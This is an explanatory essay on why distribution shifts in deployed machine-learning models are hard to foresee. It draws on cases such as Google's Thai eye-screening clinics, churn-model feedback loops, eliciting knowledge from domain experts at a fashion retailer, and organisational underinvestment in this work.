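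Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the model required better images than clinics with limited resources could always produce. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

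Google had designed the system to protect its accuracy by rejecting poor images, much as a run-time detector for OOD data does. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, and the system rejects 200 of the photographs and is right on 95% of the rest. Then 760 patients get a correct result, 40 get a wrong one and 200 get none. The system is 95% accurate on the photographs it accepts, but only 76% of all patients get a correct result.

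What happens to the other 200 depends on the workflow. At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated because they believed some of the rejected images showed healthy eyes. The designers had prevented some wrong diagnoses, but some patients may have travelled unnecessarily.

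*AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a commentary on the case, argues that Google should have studied the clinics' workflow before deployment, and that nurses and patients could have helped prevent the failures. This is convincing for the lighting and the internet connections, which a visitor could have checked in a morning, but it is less clear that anyone could have predicted how many images the system would reject. MDedge, a medical news service, reports a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a fall of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when screeners use handheld cameras without dilating the pupil. From figures like these, a team could have expected more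 rejections, but not known whether to plan for 15% or 40%. A trial with 100 patients would have measured the rejection rate to within about eight percentage points.

In fairness to Google, Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork before any widespread release, when a team should want to find such problems. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that Google then changed the procedure so that eye specialists would review the ungradable images and the system would no longer refer those patients automatically. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, and one change to the model itself, which was to adjust it to cope with imperfect images.

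*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported good accuracy among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was 94.7% accurate on sight-threatening disease, about the same as the local specialists who checked each image, and it caught 91.4% of cases, while they caught 84.8%. A system this accurate can still be frustrating to use in a clinic, and the study probably can't show whether Google's new procedure worked, because these patients attended between December 2018 and March 2020, before Google announced it. Nearly a third of patients received a referral, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor images and weak eyesight.

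Some of the nurses also discouraged patients from taking part in the study, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. If they mostly discouraged people who would struggle to travel, the study's data would under-represent those people, and anyone using the data to plan a national programme would underestimate the difficulty of referrals.

### When a successful model spoils its own data

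People's reactions to a model can mislead a team most when the model works well. Suppose a phone company's churn model flags 1,000 customers, of whom 400 would leave if the company did nothing. The company sends all 1,000 an offer, which persuades 200 of those 400 to stay. The new records then show 20% of the flagged customers leaving instead of 40%.

The company now retrains the model on these records. If the records omit the offer, the model learns that customers of this kind are fairly unlikely to leave. Suppose the company contacts only customers whose predicted risk is above 30%. The following year it contacts none of this group, and 400 out of every 1,000 leave. After the next retraining, the model flags such customers again, and the cycle repeats. The customers have not changed, but in each round the company trains the model on the results of its previous policy and uses it to choose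 a different one.

A monitor could make this worse. The model predicted that 40% would leave and only 20% did, so an engineer who did not know about the offers would conclude that the model overestimated the risk and might lower its predictions.

Adding a column for the offer solves only part of the problem. If every flagged customer received an offer, the records contain no similar customers who didn't, and the model has to extrapolate to predict what they would do. The company could withhold the offer from 100 of the 1,000 customers, chosen at random. About 40 of them would leave, compared with about 20 if they had received it, so the company would lose about 20 extra customers to estimate the risk without an offer to within ten percentage points. A retention manager might well object, especially if nobody had mentioned this before launch.

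The team could have foreseen the direction of this shift as soon as it knew that the company would act on the predictions. Its size depends on how persuasive the offer is, which nobody knows until the company makes it.

A change in how one model is used can shift the data that another receives. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a churn model to decide whom to contact and a second model to choose which promotion to send. If the retention team changes its rules about whom to contact, the second model receives a different population, perhaps one that it can't handle. The second model's engineers may see only that its inputs have shifted.

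Users can also change their behaviour in response to a model without any decision by its owner. One of Guerdan and colleagues' participants built a tool that scored school essays from one to six, and an early version almost never gave a six. Some students would not accept this and submitted 30 to 60 attempts at the same essay. A fortieth draft, revised to get a higher score, is probably unlike the essays used to train the tool.

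### From who will leave to whom an offer would persuade

After a year, the phone company's manager may realise that the company needs to know which customers an offer would persuade to stay, rather than which are likely to leave. Some customers will leave whatever the company does, and it wastes an offer on each of them.

Suppose half of the 1,000 customers have complained recently. The numbers below match the totals in the original example.

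| Customers | Number | Would leave without an offer | Would leave with an offer | Kept by the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent complaint | 500 | 220 | 150 | 70 |
| No recent complaint | 500 | 180 | 50 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 200 |

If the company can afford only 500 offers and ranks customers by their risk of leaving, it sends the offers to the customers who complained and keeps 70. If it ranks customers by how likely an offer is to persuade them, it sends the offers to the others and keeps 130. Ranking by risk therefore keeps 60 fewer customers, even if the churn model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. The customers are the same ones as before, so this failure involves no OOD data in the usual sense. The target has changed from who will leave to whom an offer will persuade, and the old test score measured only how well the model predicted the first.

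The old records also lack labels for the new target. A customer who received an offer and stayed might have stayed anyway, and nobody can observe the same customer both with and without an offer. The company can instead compare groups of customers by sending offers to a random half of each group. It will lose about 100 customers whom it could have kept, and it will learn that an offer reduces departures by about 14 points among those who complained and 26 among those who did not, give or take seven or eight points each. The 12-point gap between the groups is uncertain by about 11 points, so the experiment would only just show which group to prefer.

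The team could have learned most of this before writing any code by asking the manager what the company would do with the list, though the manager might not have known. CarCorp's staff had to work through several versions of the problem to discover what they could predict, and some changes of goal show that people have learned something.

### Writing down where a model should work

A team can record such assumptions in an operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety engineers build it from descriptions of the system and its environment. Claims about safety hold only inside the domain, so engineers need to know when the system leaves it.

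*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to performance claims in general. It treats the domain as part of the claim, so applying the claim more widely requires new evidence. One of its examples is a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with benchmarks for human drivers. Whether that comparison is valid depends on the places, road types and conditions in which the cars drove. Another million miles on the same streets would not support a claim about icy mountain roads.

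For the Thai clinics, a useful domain might have specified a particular camera, a room dark enough for clear pictures, a minimum upload speed, and a specialist who could review rejected images within a week. Someone could then have checked a clinic against this list for unmet conditions before the first patient arrived. For the churn model, the domain might limit the predictions to customers who receive no offer and require the company to test the model again before giving discounts above 20%. Engineers usually define domains by physical conditions such as weather and roads, so the team would have to add the decision that people will base on the prediction.

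A written domain may commit a team to a goal that the organisation later changes. CarCorp's target changed several times in one project, and any domain its staff wrote for the first version would soon have been useless. During development, a detailed document may therefore waste effort or discourage people from improving the goal. After release, however, people need to know what the old goal was. When the phone company's manager asks for a list of persuadable customers, a colleague can point out that the existing model has never predicted persuasion. The team can still change the goal, but it will know that the old test results no longer count as evidence.

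This works only if the change prompts somebody to look at the document. A new country or a new camera usually requires approval, and whoever approves it could check the domain first. But lenders can gradually become stricter without CarCorp approving anything. For changes like that, the team needs a date for rechecking the assumption or a measurement that would reveal the change. Hodge and colleagues add that the environment may be underspecified or even unknown when engineers design a system. In that case, the engineers can write only a provisional domain, and should probably keep it narrow until they have seen the environment.

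### Mapping how one change leads to another

Leest and colleagues propose a causal system map to show how a change in one part of a system affects another, which a list of conditions does not show. The map has one view of the whole system, separate views of the parts that different teams maintain, and a view of the outside world. Arrows run from causes to effects, for example from customers' activity to the recorded activity, then to the predicted risk, the decision to send an offer, and the customer's response.

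Each quantity in the map has a mechanism, which is the way it depends on its direct causes. For a quantity Xⱼ with direct causes PAⱼ, the mechanism is the distribution

P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

When a quantity shifts, either one of its causes has shifted or its own mechanism has changed. Suppose younger customers use a service ten times a month and older ones four times. With equal numbers of each, average use is seven. If average use falls to 5.8, the age mix may have changed, with younger customers now making up only 30% of the total and both groups behaving as before. But if the groups are still equal in size, something else has reduced their activity or the record of it, such as a service outage or a faulty program that has stopped counting some visits. An engineer should repair the program but might retrain the model if customers have permanently changed their habits.

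Leest and colleagues want software to make this comparison automatically. It would first identify the team whose part of the system best explains the shift, then look for the faulty component, and look for a cause outside the system if it found no fault. The researchers designed the maps to explain past shifts, but a team could also use one before release by following the arrows and asking who might change each mechanism. In the churn map, the arrow from the offer to the customer's response would lead them to the feedback problem. In a map of the Thai clinics, they could trace the effects of poor light from a bad image to a rejection and a long journey for the patient.

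Neither this use nor the maps in general have been tested. Leest and colleagues offer illustrations and a plan for experiments but no results yet. The automatic version needs records that connect each decision to the data behind it, and few existing tools provide records that detailed. Several teams would also have to keep the map up to date. The most serious limit for anticipation is that people can only draw causes they have thought of. If nobody at Google had known about the dark rooms, the map would have had no arrow for them. Similarly, the automatic procedure can end without an answer when the true cause is missing.

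### Assistants without a fixed purpose

Written domains are harder to use for general-purpose assistants because users choose the purpose. Hodge and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cars at the highest level of automation, which have to drive anywhere, so their domain excludes nothing. A domain of "any question from anyone" likewise doesn't help a team decide what to test.

Even a narrower list of topics can miss an important change. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a study in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but less than 35% of the time when volunteers asked the questions. The article attributes the poor results to how volunteers prompted them. Both uses would count as "medical questions", so a description of the domain would have to specify who is asking and how much relevant information they are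 likely to give.

The objection is therefore right about an assistant as a whole, but not about every claim made about one. A company can claim that its assistant translates business emails between Spanish and English, test that on real emails, and make no claim about chest pain. People will still ask about it, and the company has to decide whether the assistant should answer. The written claim at least prevents anyone from treating the translation score as evidence about medical advice.

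A firm that builds one product on such an assistant has an easier task. A bank, for example, can limit its chatbot to questions about accounts and fees and have it refuse or redirect other requests. The bank may not know which stages of the model's training covered banking. Its supplier may also replace the model, but the bank can ask for notice and rerun its tests.

The bank will also know when it plans to give the chatbot new powers. These may bring new kinds of request, which replayed conversations would miss, but they can also make familiar requests riskier. If a customer asked "can I move £500 to my savings?", the chatbot might previously have explained how to do it. If it can now make the transfer itself, a misunderstanding that once produced a confusing answer may leave the customer without enough money for the rent. Comparing old and new versions of such requests would show no shift,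 so the bank has to set a new limit on acceptable errors before it turns the feature on.

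## Why is it hard to learn from domain experts what might change?

A domain expert is someone who knows the field in which a model will work, such as a loan officer, a nurse or a shop manager. The person at the bank who knows when the chatbot will start moving money may well be one. Developers could learn about many shifts by asking domain experts, but they struggle to get their time. The experts they do reach may be unable to explain what they know, or may never be asked the right question.

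### Knowledge that is missing from the data

Several examples come from a fashion company with about 180 shops in North America, which *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* calls Weave. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed its AI developers from October 2019 to December 2023. They studied how developers learn about other people's work, so their evidence about foreseeing shifts is incidental.

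Weave's allocators decide how much stock to send to each shop. Software gives them a sales forecast, which they adjust for things like upcoming events and marketing campaigns. A district manager described a shopping centre whose owner ran for mayor and held special events there in November, which affected how many people visited the shop. A manager who followed the campaign could have predicted this change, which a model trained on earlier Novembers would have missed.

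Experts may also know what the records really mean. Weave's shop managers had to enter sales forecasts into a spreadsheet that capped their staff hours. One admitted to typing a random number and adjusting it until payroll came to 5% of sales, so a model trained on these entries would partly learn the managers' workaround. Some shops also sold to "porters", traders who buy discounted goods in bulk to resell and rarely need help from staff. If Weave ended the discounts and the porters stopped coming, a shop might need more staff to make the same sales. A shop manager could anticipate this concept shift.

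Domain experts can also help identify rare cases and shortcuts. A nurse who has met patients with an artificial eye can ask what an eye-screening model would do with one, even if the training images include none. A dermatologist knows that doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. A model trained on such photographs could learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer, and would be less reliable in a clinic where nobody draws on the skin.

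### How many failures can people foresee?

In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) uses "context shift" for meaningful changes in how data come about, such as who appears in them or how people collected them. He writes that "human intuition can identify many out-of-distribution contexts". His standard example is a cow on a beach. Most training photographs show cows on grass, so a model may rely on the grass, and a person can guess this without running any tests.

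Groh gives no citation or experiment for that sentence. He does list features that researchers have found useful for testing models, including skin colour in face recognition, the number of people in a video in deepfake detection, and surgical markings in medical images. These examples show that people can name contexts that matter, but not how many a typical team would name before release or how many of its guesses would be wrong.

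One of his cases can support either side. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces by gender, and found error rates of up to 35% for women with dark skin and less than 1% for men with light skin. They thought of the right comparison, but only after companies were already selling the programs. The companies either hadn't thought of it or hadn't acted on it.

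Another case in the same paper counts against the claim. Researchers built new test sets for two well-known image collections, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, and they found no obvious difference in the pictures to explain it. People may be good at imagining a cow on a beach but still miss many small changes that also lower accuracy. Only two of the 18 developers who examined the room classifier raised the distribution shift unprompted. Domain experts might do better, but Groh's examples do not test this.

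He suggests asking who appears in the data and who labelled it, when and where people collected it, and how money or technology influenced what they collected. He also concedes that getting knowledge from experts, called elicitation, "is not a solved problem".

### Experts who answer to somebody else

The developers at Weave had no authority over the people whose work they needed to understand. Narayanan and colleagues compare two projects in which the same developers used much the same methods but got very different results.

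| | Allocating stock | Scheduling shop staff |
|---|---|---|
| People who did the task | 10 allocators | About 180 shop managers |
| Who could arrange meetings | One manager, who supervised all ten | Regional managers, then district managers, for each shop |
| Importance of the task to them | The core of their job | One of many duties |
| How they did it | Much the same way | Differently from shop to shop |
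| Outcome | All allocators had the new tool by early 2022 | A trial in 20 shops had no effect, and Weave dropped the tool |

The head of the allocators emailed each of them to say they should offer the developers interview times, and they did. For the other project, the developers chose nine shop managers and eventually reached five. On one visit to Los Angeles, they waited nearly half an hour and saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy changing the window display.

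The shop manager understandably put her window display ahead of talking to developers. A poor display could lose her sales that week, and her own manager would notice the window first. The benefit of talking to developers was distant and might go to somebody else. She would probably have given no higher priority to a request to describe next year's likely changes.

The developers also got conflicting answers. The finance team wanted to control payroll as a share of sales, district managers wanted staff hours to follow the number of visitors, and shop managers wanted to keep senior staff on a full 40 hours a week because cutting hours would hurt morale. Each group would presumably foresee different changes too. Finance would know about next year's payroll target, a district manager about events at the shopping centre, and a shop manager about an experienced salesperson who is thinking of leaving.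 A developer who interviewed only one group could therefore get a confident but incomplete forecast.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the features in the middle rows of the table. This is plausible, but the two projects differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Scheduling may also be a harder problem.

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022) and found that access to domain experts was a bottleneck. They asked mainly about cooperation between data scientists and software engineers, and only two of the 45 were domain experts, so the study largely reflects the developers' view.

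In some of these organisations, the team building the model got its data from a product team, which might have got it from a third team. One participant wanted to spend a week or two with a single person who understood the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". The model teams had little power to insist on getting help. Another participant could not get help from the company's data warehouse team because nobody could easily measure what the project would contribute to profits.

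Some shifts began when colleagues changed a data source without telling the model team. An engineer who redefines a column knows about the change beforehand, but may not know that a model depends on it. Participants in a few organisations recommended announcing such changes in advance. An announcement takes much less of an expert's time than an interview, though somebody has to keep a list of who needs to know.

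What developers learn from a single interview at the start of a project can also become outdated. Experts interviewed in January can't mention a campaign that the marketing team decides on in March. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that companies set a deadline for experts to answer developers' requests, or appoint product managers with some authority over the experts. Either would probably help developers reach experts, but a meeting can still be unproductive, as the distracted shop managers show.

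### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Even a willing expert may not be able to explain a good judgement. When a developer asked an allocator how he decided to override a forecast, the allocator said it was hard to explain, "a feeling you get after doing this for a while". He knew that a particular shop would sell a product more slowly than the software predicted, but could not give a rule for recognising such shops.

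Experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, which researchers call tacit knowledge. One way to learn it is to watch the expert work and ask about one decision at a time. Suppose the software recommends sending 200 bags to a shop, and the employee who allocates stock sends 120. She may have no general rule, but if the developer asks what is different about this shop, she may remember that roadworks will soon close the car park. The developer can then ask which other shops depend on a car park.

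Researchers seldom report watching experts at work or asking them to think aloud. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) examined 28 papers and identified 73 "elicitation paths", each a distinct combination of purpose, type of knowledge and method. Three of the paths involved observation and two involved thinking aloud. For 24 paths, the papers did not explain how the researchers had obtained the knowledge.

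Developers and domain experts can also misunderstand each other because they use words differently. Nahar and colleagues found that data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time. The difference in vocabulary between a developer and a shop manager is probably wider. A manager asked "do you expect a distribution shift?" might reasonably think of the staff rota or the delivery schedule. The developer could get much the same information, in words the manager already uses, by asking "Who will come in December who doesn't come in June?"

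### Fear of being replaced

Experts may also withhold or obscure what they know because they fear losing power or their jobs, as earlier research cited by Narayanan and colleagues found. But at Weave, the allocators at first asked how the project was going and made specific suggestions, although it concerned the core of their work, while the shop managers, whose main tasks were not at stake, showed little interest. Narayanan and colleagues think the allocators cooperated because they hoped to influence a tool they would use every day.

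One allocator seemed confident that the company would always need people like him. If it had perfect forecasts, he said, "you wouldn't need us anymore… But you don't!" The developers then switched the forecasting method from a simple weighted moving average of past sales to a neural network. By December 2023, less than two years after the tool reached all the allocators, Weave had about half as many.

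The allocators cooperated before anyone lost a job, so their cooperation does not show that the fear is rare. Allocators at another company who heard about Weave might well be less helpful.

The cuts may also have made later shifts harder to foresee. Narayanan and colleagues describe the new tool as forecasting sales with a better algorithm, which the developers tested on past data, but do not mention any input for upcoming events. If the tool has none, somebody still has to adjust the forecasts for events such as a shopping centre's owner running for mayor, and Weave now has fewer people with experience of doing so.

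### Asking for labels instead of forecasts

Developers who do get an expert's time often use it for something other than learning what might change. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 publications about building machine-learning systems, all with a term such as "domain expert" or "expert knowledge" in the title. They recorded what the experts did, counting a publication more than once if its experts had several roles. In 37 instances experts supplied data such as labels, and in 32 they explained or checked part of an established process. In only four did they help decide what the model should predict or how people should use it.

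The review has no category for experts predicting what will change. Some may have made such predictions in conversation, particularly in the 18 instances where they gave general advice about the problem. But an expert labelling a stack of images has little chance to mention that the hospital will replace its scanners in the spring. The label describes what is in the old image, and the labelling program probably has nowhere to write anything else.

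Asking experts what might change would take little extra time. A radiologist who spends one minute on each scan needs about 83 hours to label 5,000 of them. An hour spent discussing what will be different next year would add about 1%.

Developers also have to decide whom to ask. Of the 112 publications Díaz and Smith reviewed, 51 did not explicitly define "expert". The definitions that were stated, or that Díaz and Smith could infer, usually rested on education or a job. Such definitions can miss people with relevant knowledge. In another study they describe, social work students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence, and the community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed despite their training. People who live in a neighbourhood would probably also be the first to notice when a phrase used there changes meaning.

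These counts come from published papers with certain words in their titles, so companies may use experts differently. The fashion company's developers, for example, spent months learning how people worked before choosing what to build.

### How the question shapes the answer

Even with an hour of an expert's time, a developer has to decide what to ask. The survey by Kerrigan and colleagues covers knowledge for building models in general, but much of its advice would apply to forecasting a shift.

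People seem to reason more easily about frequencies than about probabilities on a continuous scale. In the example with two groups of customers, "how many of the next 100 customers will come from group B?" is therefore likely to work better than "what is the probability that a customer belongs to B?". People may also find it more natural to say whether something has an effect than how large the effect is. A marketing manager could first say whether a campaign will attract younger customers, and then guess how far the average age will fall.

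Experts tend to give obvious answers to open questions. One paper in the survey, on diagrams of which quantities influence which others, favors asking experts about particular links that the program is unsure of. Experts who choose what to share may offer the "easiest" or clearest knowledge, which the data probably already contain. Similarly, a shop manager asked "what might change next year?" may say that December will be busy, which last year's sales records already show. Asking "What did you sell a lot of last year that you won't stock this year?" is more likely to produce new information.

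However, a developer can ask a specific question only about a possibility that somebody has already considered. No developer would have thought to ask whether the owner of the shopping centre was planning to run for mayor. It probably makes sense to start with an open question and then ask specific ones about whatever the answer leaves out.

The wording of a question can also bias the answer. If the developer first says that group B made up 10% of customers last year, the expert's estimate may stay too close to 10%, an effect called anchoring. Experts may also overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a flood like the one that closed the shop last winter, which is called the availability heuristic. Kerrigan and colleagues add that showing experts the training data can lead them to repeat what is already in it. Only five of the 28 papers mentioned that experts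 might have biases like these.

The survey also describes ways to check an expert's answer. Suppose a marketing manager says that group B's future share is as likely to be above 40% as below it. The developer can ask which side she would bet on if a correct bet won a prize. If she would rather bet on "below", her real estimate is lower than 40%. Developers can also ask several experts and either have them agree on an answer or combine their answers by a fixed rule. The papers mentioned no check in 55 of the 73 paths.

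### Writing down expected events

Once an expert has described a likely event, somebody has to record it in a form useful later. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called Expert Monitoring. In this method, developers interview people from departments such as marketing and product development about events that could change the relation between inputs and answers. They also search the model's history for events that reduced its accuracy.

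For each event they write a scenario. It names the model, describes the event, estimates how the inputs will change, and rates the event's likelihood as low, moderate or high. It also covers how severe the effect on the model will be, how quickly it will appear and how long it will last. The expert can also recommend a response. If the effect will be brief, for example, switching temporarily to a simpler model may be better than retraining the existing one.

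Leest and colleagues illustrate the need for domain experts with an imaginary online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. In one case, the shop advertises to young people and its customers become younger, but the model's predictions remain valid. In another, a competitor advertises to young people, and the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start to leave. Both events change the model's inputs, but only the second makes its predictions wrong. Without labels, an engineer would have trouble telling which change matters, while somebody in marketing may know about both campaigns.

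After release, when the inputs shift, software compares each scenario with the recent data. The comparison uses the Bayes factor:

BF = P(D | M) / P(D | M₀)

Here D is the recent data, M is the scenario, and M₀ is a reference model in which the inputs still look like the training data. A Bayes factor of 5 means the recent data is five times as probable under the scenario as under the reference model. The engineer on call, who may know little about the business, sees which scenarios fit best.

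In an invented example, the average age of a shop's customers is normally 35 and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3. A marketing manager expects a campaign to reduce it to 20, and it actually falls to 26. If she gave her estimate a standard deviation of 5, the Bayes factor in favor of the campaign is about 26, and the software correctly attributes the change to it. If she was too sure of the same estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 1, the software calculates that her scenario is far less likely than no change.

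In tests by Leest and colleagues, the software likewise identified scenarios more accurately when estimates were close to the truth, and it could still work with poor estimates if the expert had marked them as uncertain. But the scenarios were simulated. The researchers leave for later work whether real experts can describe events in enough detail, whether the software would identify real events accurately, and whether engineers would find the approach helpful.

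The method also depends on the list of scenarios being fairly complete. Suppose a rival shop closes and its young customers come to this one, but nobody has written a scenario for that. If the average age again falls to 26, the Bayes factor for the marketing campaign is again about 26, because the software compares the campaign scenario only with no change. The software could then identify the wrong cause and, if the company has automated its responses, trigger the wrong response.

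Leest and colleagues designed the scenarios mainly for monitoring, but a team could also use them before release by reweighting its old test results to match the customer mix expected in each scenario. For the competitor's campaign, the team would also have to guess how many young customers would leave.

### Cards that prompt the discussion

A workshop can bring together people who each know about a different part of the problem. *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, presents one designed for healthcare and social welfare organisations. The workshop covers problems that arise between a model and the people and routines around it. Only some of these problems involve distribution shift.

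Participants receive 11 cards, each naming a common difficulty, such as "Data Inconsistencies", "Mismatched Objectives" or "Disrupted Workflows". The back of each card has a realistic example and discussion questions. Participants choose the difficulties that matter most for their own project, try to think of eight remedies in eight minutes, and combine their ideas with a list of suggested ones. The researchers first created a digital version, but switched to physical cards because participants in a pilot found the online workshop frustrating.

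The cards can remind people of things they know but would not think to mention. For example, a nurse from the dimly lit Thai clinics would probably have mentioned the lighting if shown the card called "Poor Environmental Conditions". Participants also don't need technical vocabulary, and managers, data scientists and frontline staff use the cards in the same room, where they can hear each other's answers.

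Reinmund and colleagues tried the method with 26 practitioners at two British organisations. They report that it helped participants see how the model and the organisation's routines depended on each other, and that the cards encouraged discussion. Participants found the ready-made remedies too prescriptive, so the researchers revised them. This is better evidence than the simulations for Expert Monitoring, because it comes from staff discussing real projects. But the researchers studied what participants valued in the method, and a workshop can feel useful even if the problems people list never occur and others do. To measure foresight, somebody would have to keep the lists and compare them with what went wrong a year later.

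### When the experts are wrong too

Experts can also be sincerely mistaken. Weave's finance managers suspected that some shops had high payroll costs because the shop managers lacked skill. The developers found other likely reasons, including the shop's size, its porters and the shop managers' concern for morale. The finance managers knew the payroll figures well, but seem to have known less about what happened in the shops.

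Kerrigan and colleagues cite the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who notes that experts tend to be overconfident. The allocators may be an example, since they all seemed to agree that their estimates were often better than the software's. They may have been right about the old software, but Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the improved forecasts needed much less human intervention than the allocators had imagined. However, the decision to employ fewer allocators does not prove that their judgement had little value.

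A team can test whether an expert is overconfident if it has kept the expert's past forecasts. If the expert gave 20 ranges, each with a stated 80% chance of containing the true figure, about 16 should contain it. If only ten do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, and the team should widen the expert's next range before using it to predict a model's accuracy. Few teams will have such records, because few ask experts for forecasts.

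This check works only for familiar kinds of change, because an expert's experience also comes from the past and may be a poor guide to something new. The marketing staff behind the "buy one, get two free" promotion had not seen how the shop's customers would respond to such a large discount. They could have warned the developers that the old data might soon be misleading, but they might have been wrong about whether customers would stay.

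Asking more experts may not reveal much more about what might change, because people who have worked through the same seasons with the same software may fail to imagine the same things. The developers at Weave found the allocators' accounts so similar that they felt no need to keep interviewing all ten. A recent recruit from another retailer might know less about Weave but be the only person who has seen what happens when a shop gives away two items with every purchase.

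## Why do organisations often give this work little time and money?

Most of the remedies so far take staff time. Someone has to photograph ordinary kitchens, watch an allocator override a forecast, or run a small trial in a clinic before launch. Developers may see the value of this work but not get three weeks to do it, because their managers decide how they spend their time.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle responsible AI, a broad term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, and all involved people who work in industry. More than 120 mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

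Practitioners in these studies say their teams are understaffed, partly because companies assign engineers to building models first. Product teams set the deadlines, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Leaders often object if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burn out, and others move to projects with more resources. A few companies have set up review boards for difficult cases, but these often lack clear authority or a fixed place in the development process.

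The situation has improved since about 2023. More companies have dedicated staff and regular procedures for testing fairness, and at some, employees' performance targets include keeping good records of a model's continuing evaluation. Practitioners still report that far fewer staff work on responsible AI than on building models.

### How far the review covers distribution shift

Deng and colleagues searched for words such as "fairness", "ethics", "bias" and "safety", but not for "robustness" or "distribution shift". They also followed citations, so they may have found some relevant studies anyway. Their review comes closest to discussing OOD data in a remark that practitioners working on autonomous vehicles need scenario-based tests. None of the specialist jobs it lists is obviously about foreseeing changes in data.

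It isn't clear whether companies neglect robustness as much as fairness. Two of the surveys in the review found that practitioners gave reliability and safety a higher priority than fairness, while two others found that fairness was among the higher priorities. Companies have a commercial reason to care about a model that stops working, so they may fund robustness better than fairness. The review is therefore good evidence that companies give little time and money to work of this general kind, but weaker evidence of how little they give to robustness.

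Most of the 161 studies also rely on what practitioners say about their own employers. Interviews were the most common method, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and their managers might give different reasons for the lack of time.

### A calculation a manager might make

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of failing badly because of a shift. The failure would cost the company $500,000 in refunds, repairs and lost customers. Six weeks of work, costing $30,000, would halve the chance. On average, the work is worth

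(10% − 5%) × $500,000 = $25,000

to the company. That is $5,000 less than it costs, so the manager declines. But the failure would also cost the model's users $500,000. If their losses count too, the work is worth $50,000, which is $20,000 more than it costs.

More generally, the work pays for the company if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of failure, r is the share of that chance the work removes, L is the company's own loss and C is the cost of the work.

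The manager may have refused because they misjudged the risk. The work pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 12%, and nobody can tell 10% from 12% for a model that has never been in use. If the true chance is 20%, the work is worth $50,000 to the company alone, and refusing it harms the company. Alternatively, the manager may have every figure right, and the company declines because somebody else would bear half the loss. Better information about shifts would help only if the manager has misjudged the risk.

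Delaying the launch can cost more than the wages. If the work delays the release by six weeks, and each week costs $10,000 in lost profit, the total cost rises to $90,000. That is more than the work is worth, even counting the users' losses, so a manager who refuses to delay the launch may be right. Doing the same work alongside development might not delay the release at all. Deng and colleagues report that responsible-AI work commonly fails because it is left until just before deployment or after it.

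Managers can't easily learn from experience whether this work is worth paying for. Those who skip it will see no failure in 90% of releases, and those who pay for it will see none in 95%. A company would have to compare more than 400 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Most managers who skip the work will reasonably conclude from their own careers that it was unnecessary.

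### Risks that nobody puts on the list

The manager in the example considered the risk, but in many companies nobody may raise it, as a study of a related problem suggests. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 practitioners about why companies do so little to defend models against adversarial attacks, in which somebody deliberately supplies misleading inputs or training data, or queries a model to extract private information. The study is only indirect evidence about ordinary shifts, such as customers growing older or buying a new camera, because those don't involve anybody searching for a model's weak points. It is still relevant because preparing for either problem means thinking about inputs that are missing from the test set, usually before anybody has complained.

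Nearly half of the participants had not heard of the field, and only one had put a defence in place. Participants learned what their projects, courses and employers required, which almost never included attacks. Project requirements often came from clients and managers, who participants thought probably knew little about the subject. Clients and managers therefore didn't know to ask for this work or fund it, and participants rarely did it without being asked.

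Some participants also believed they were already safe. One participant's company let outside customers send inputs to its models over the internet. He thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's own systems, but an attacker could probably construct misleading inputs through the public connection. For him, p was close to zero, so no reasonable cost would have seemed worth paying.

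When the interviewers explained the danger, several participants wanted to learn more, which suggests that information alone would change some decisions. Others still considered security a separate field. Even those who were interested would have had to persuade somebody to give them time, and one said projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals".

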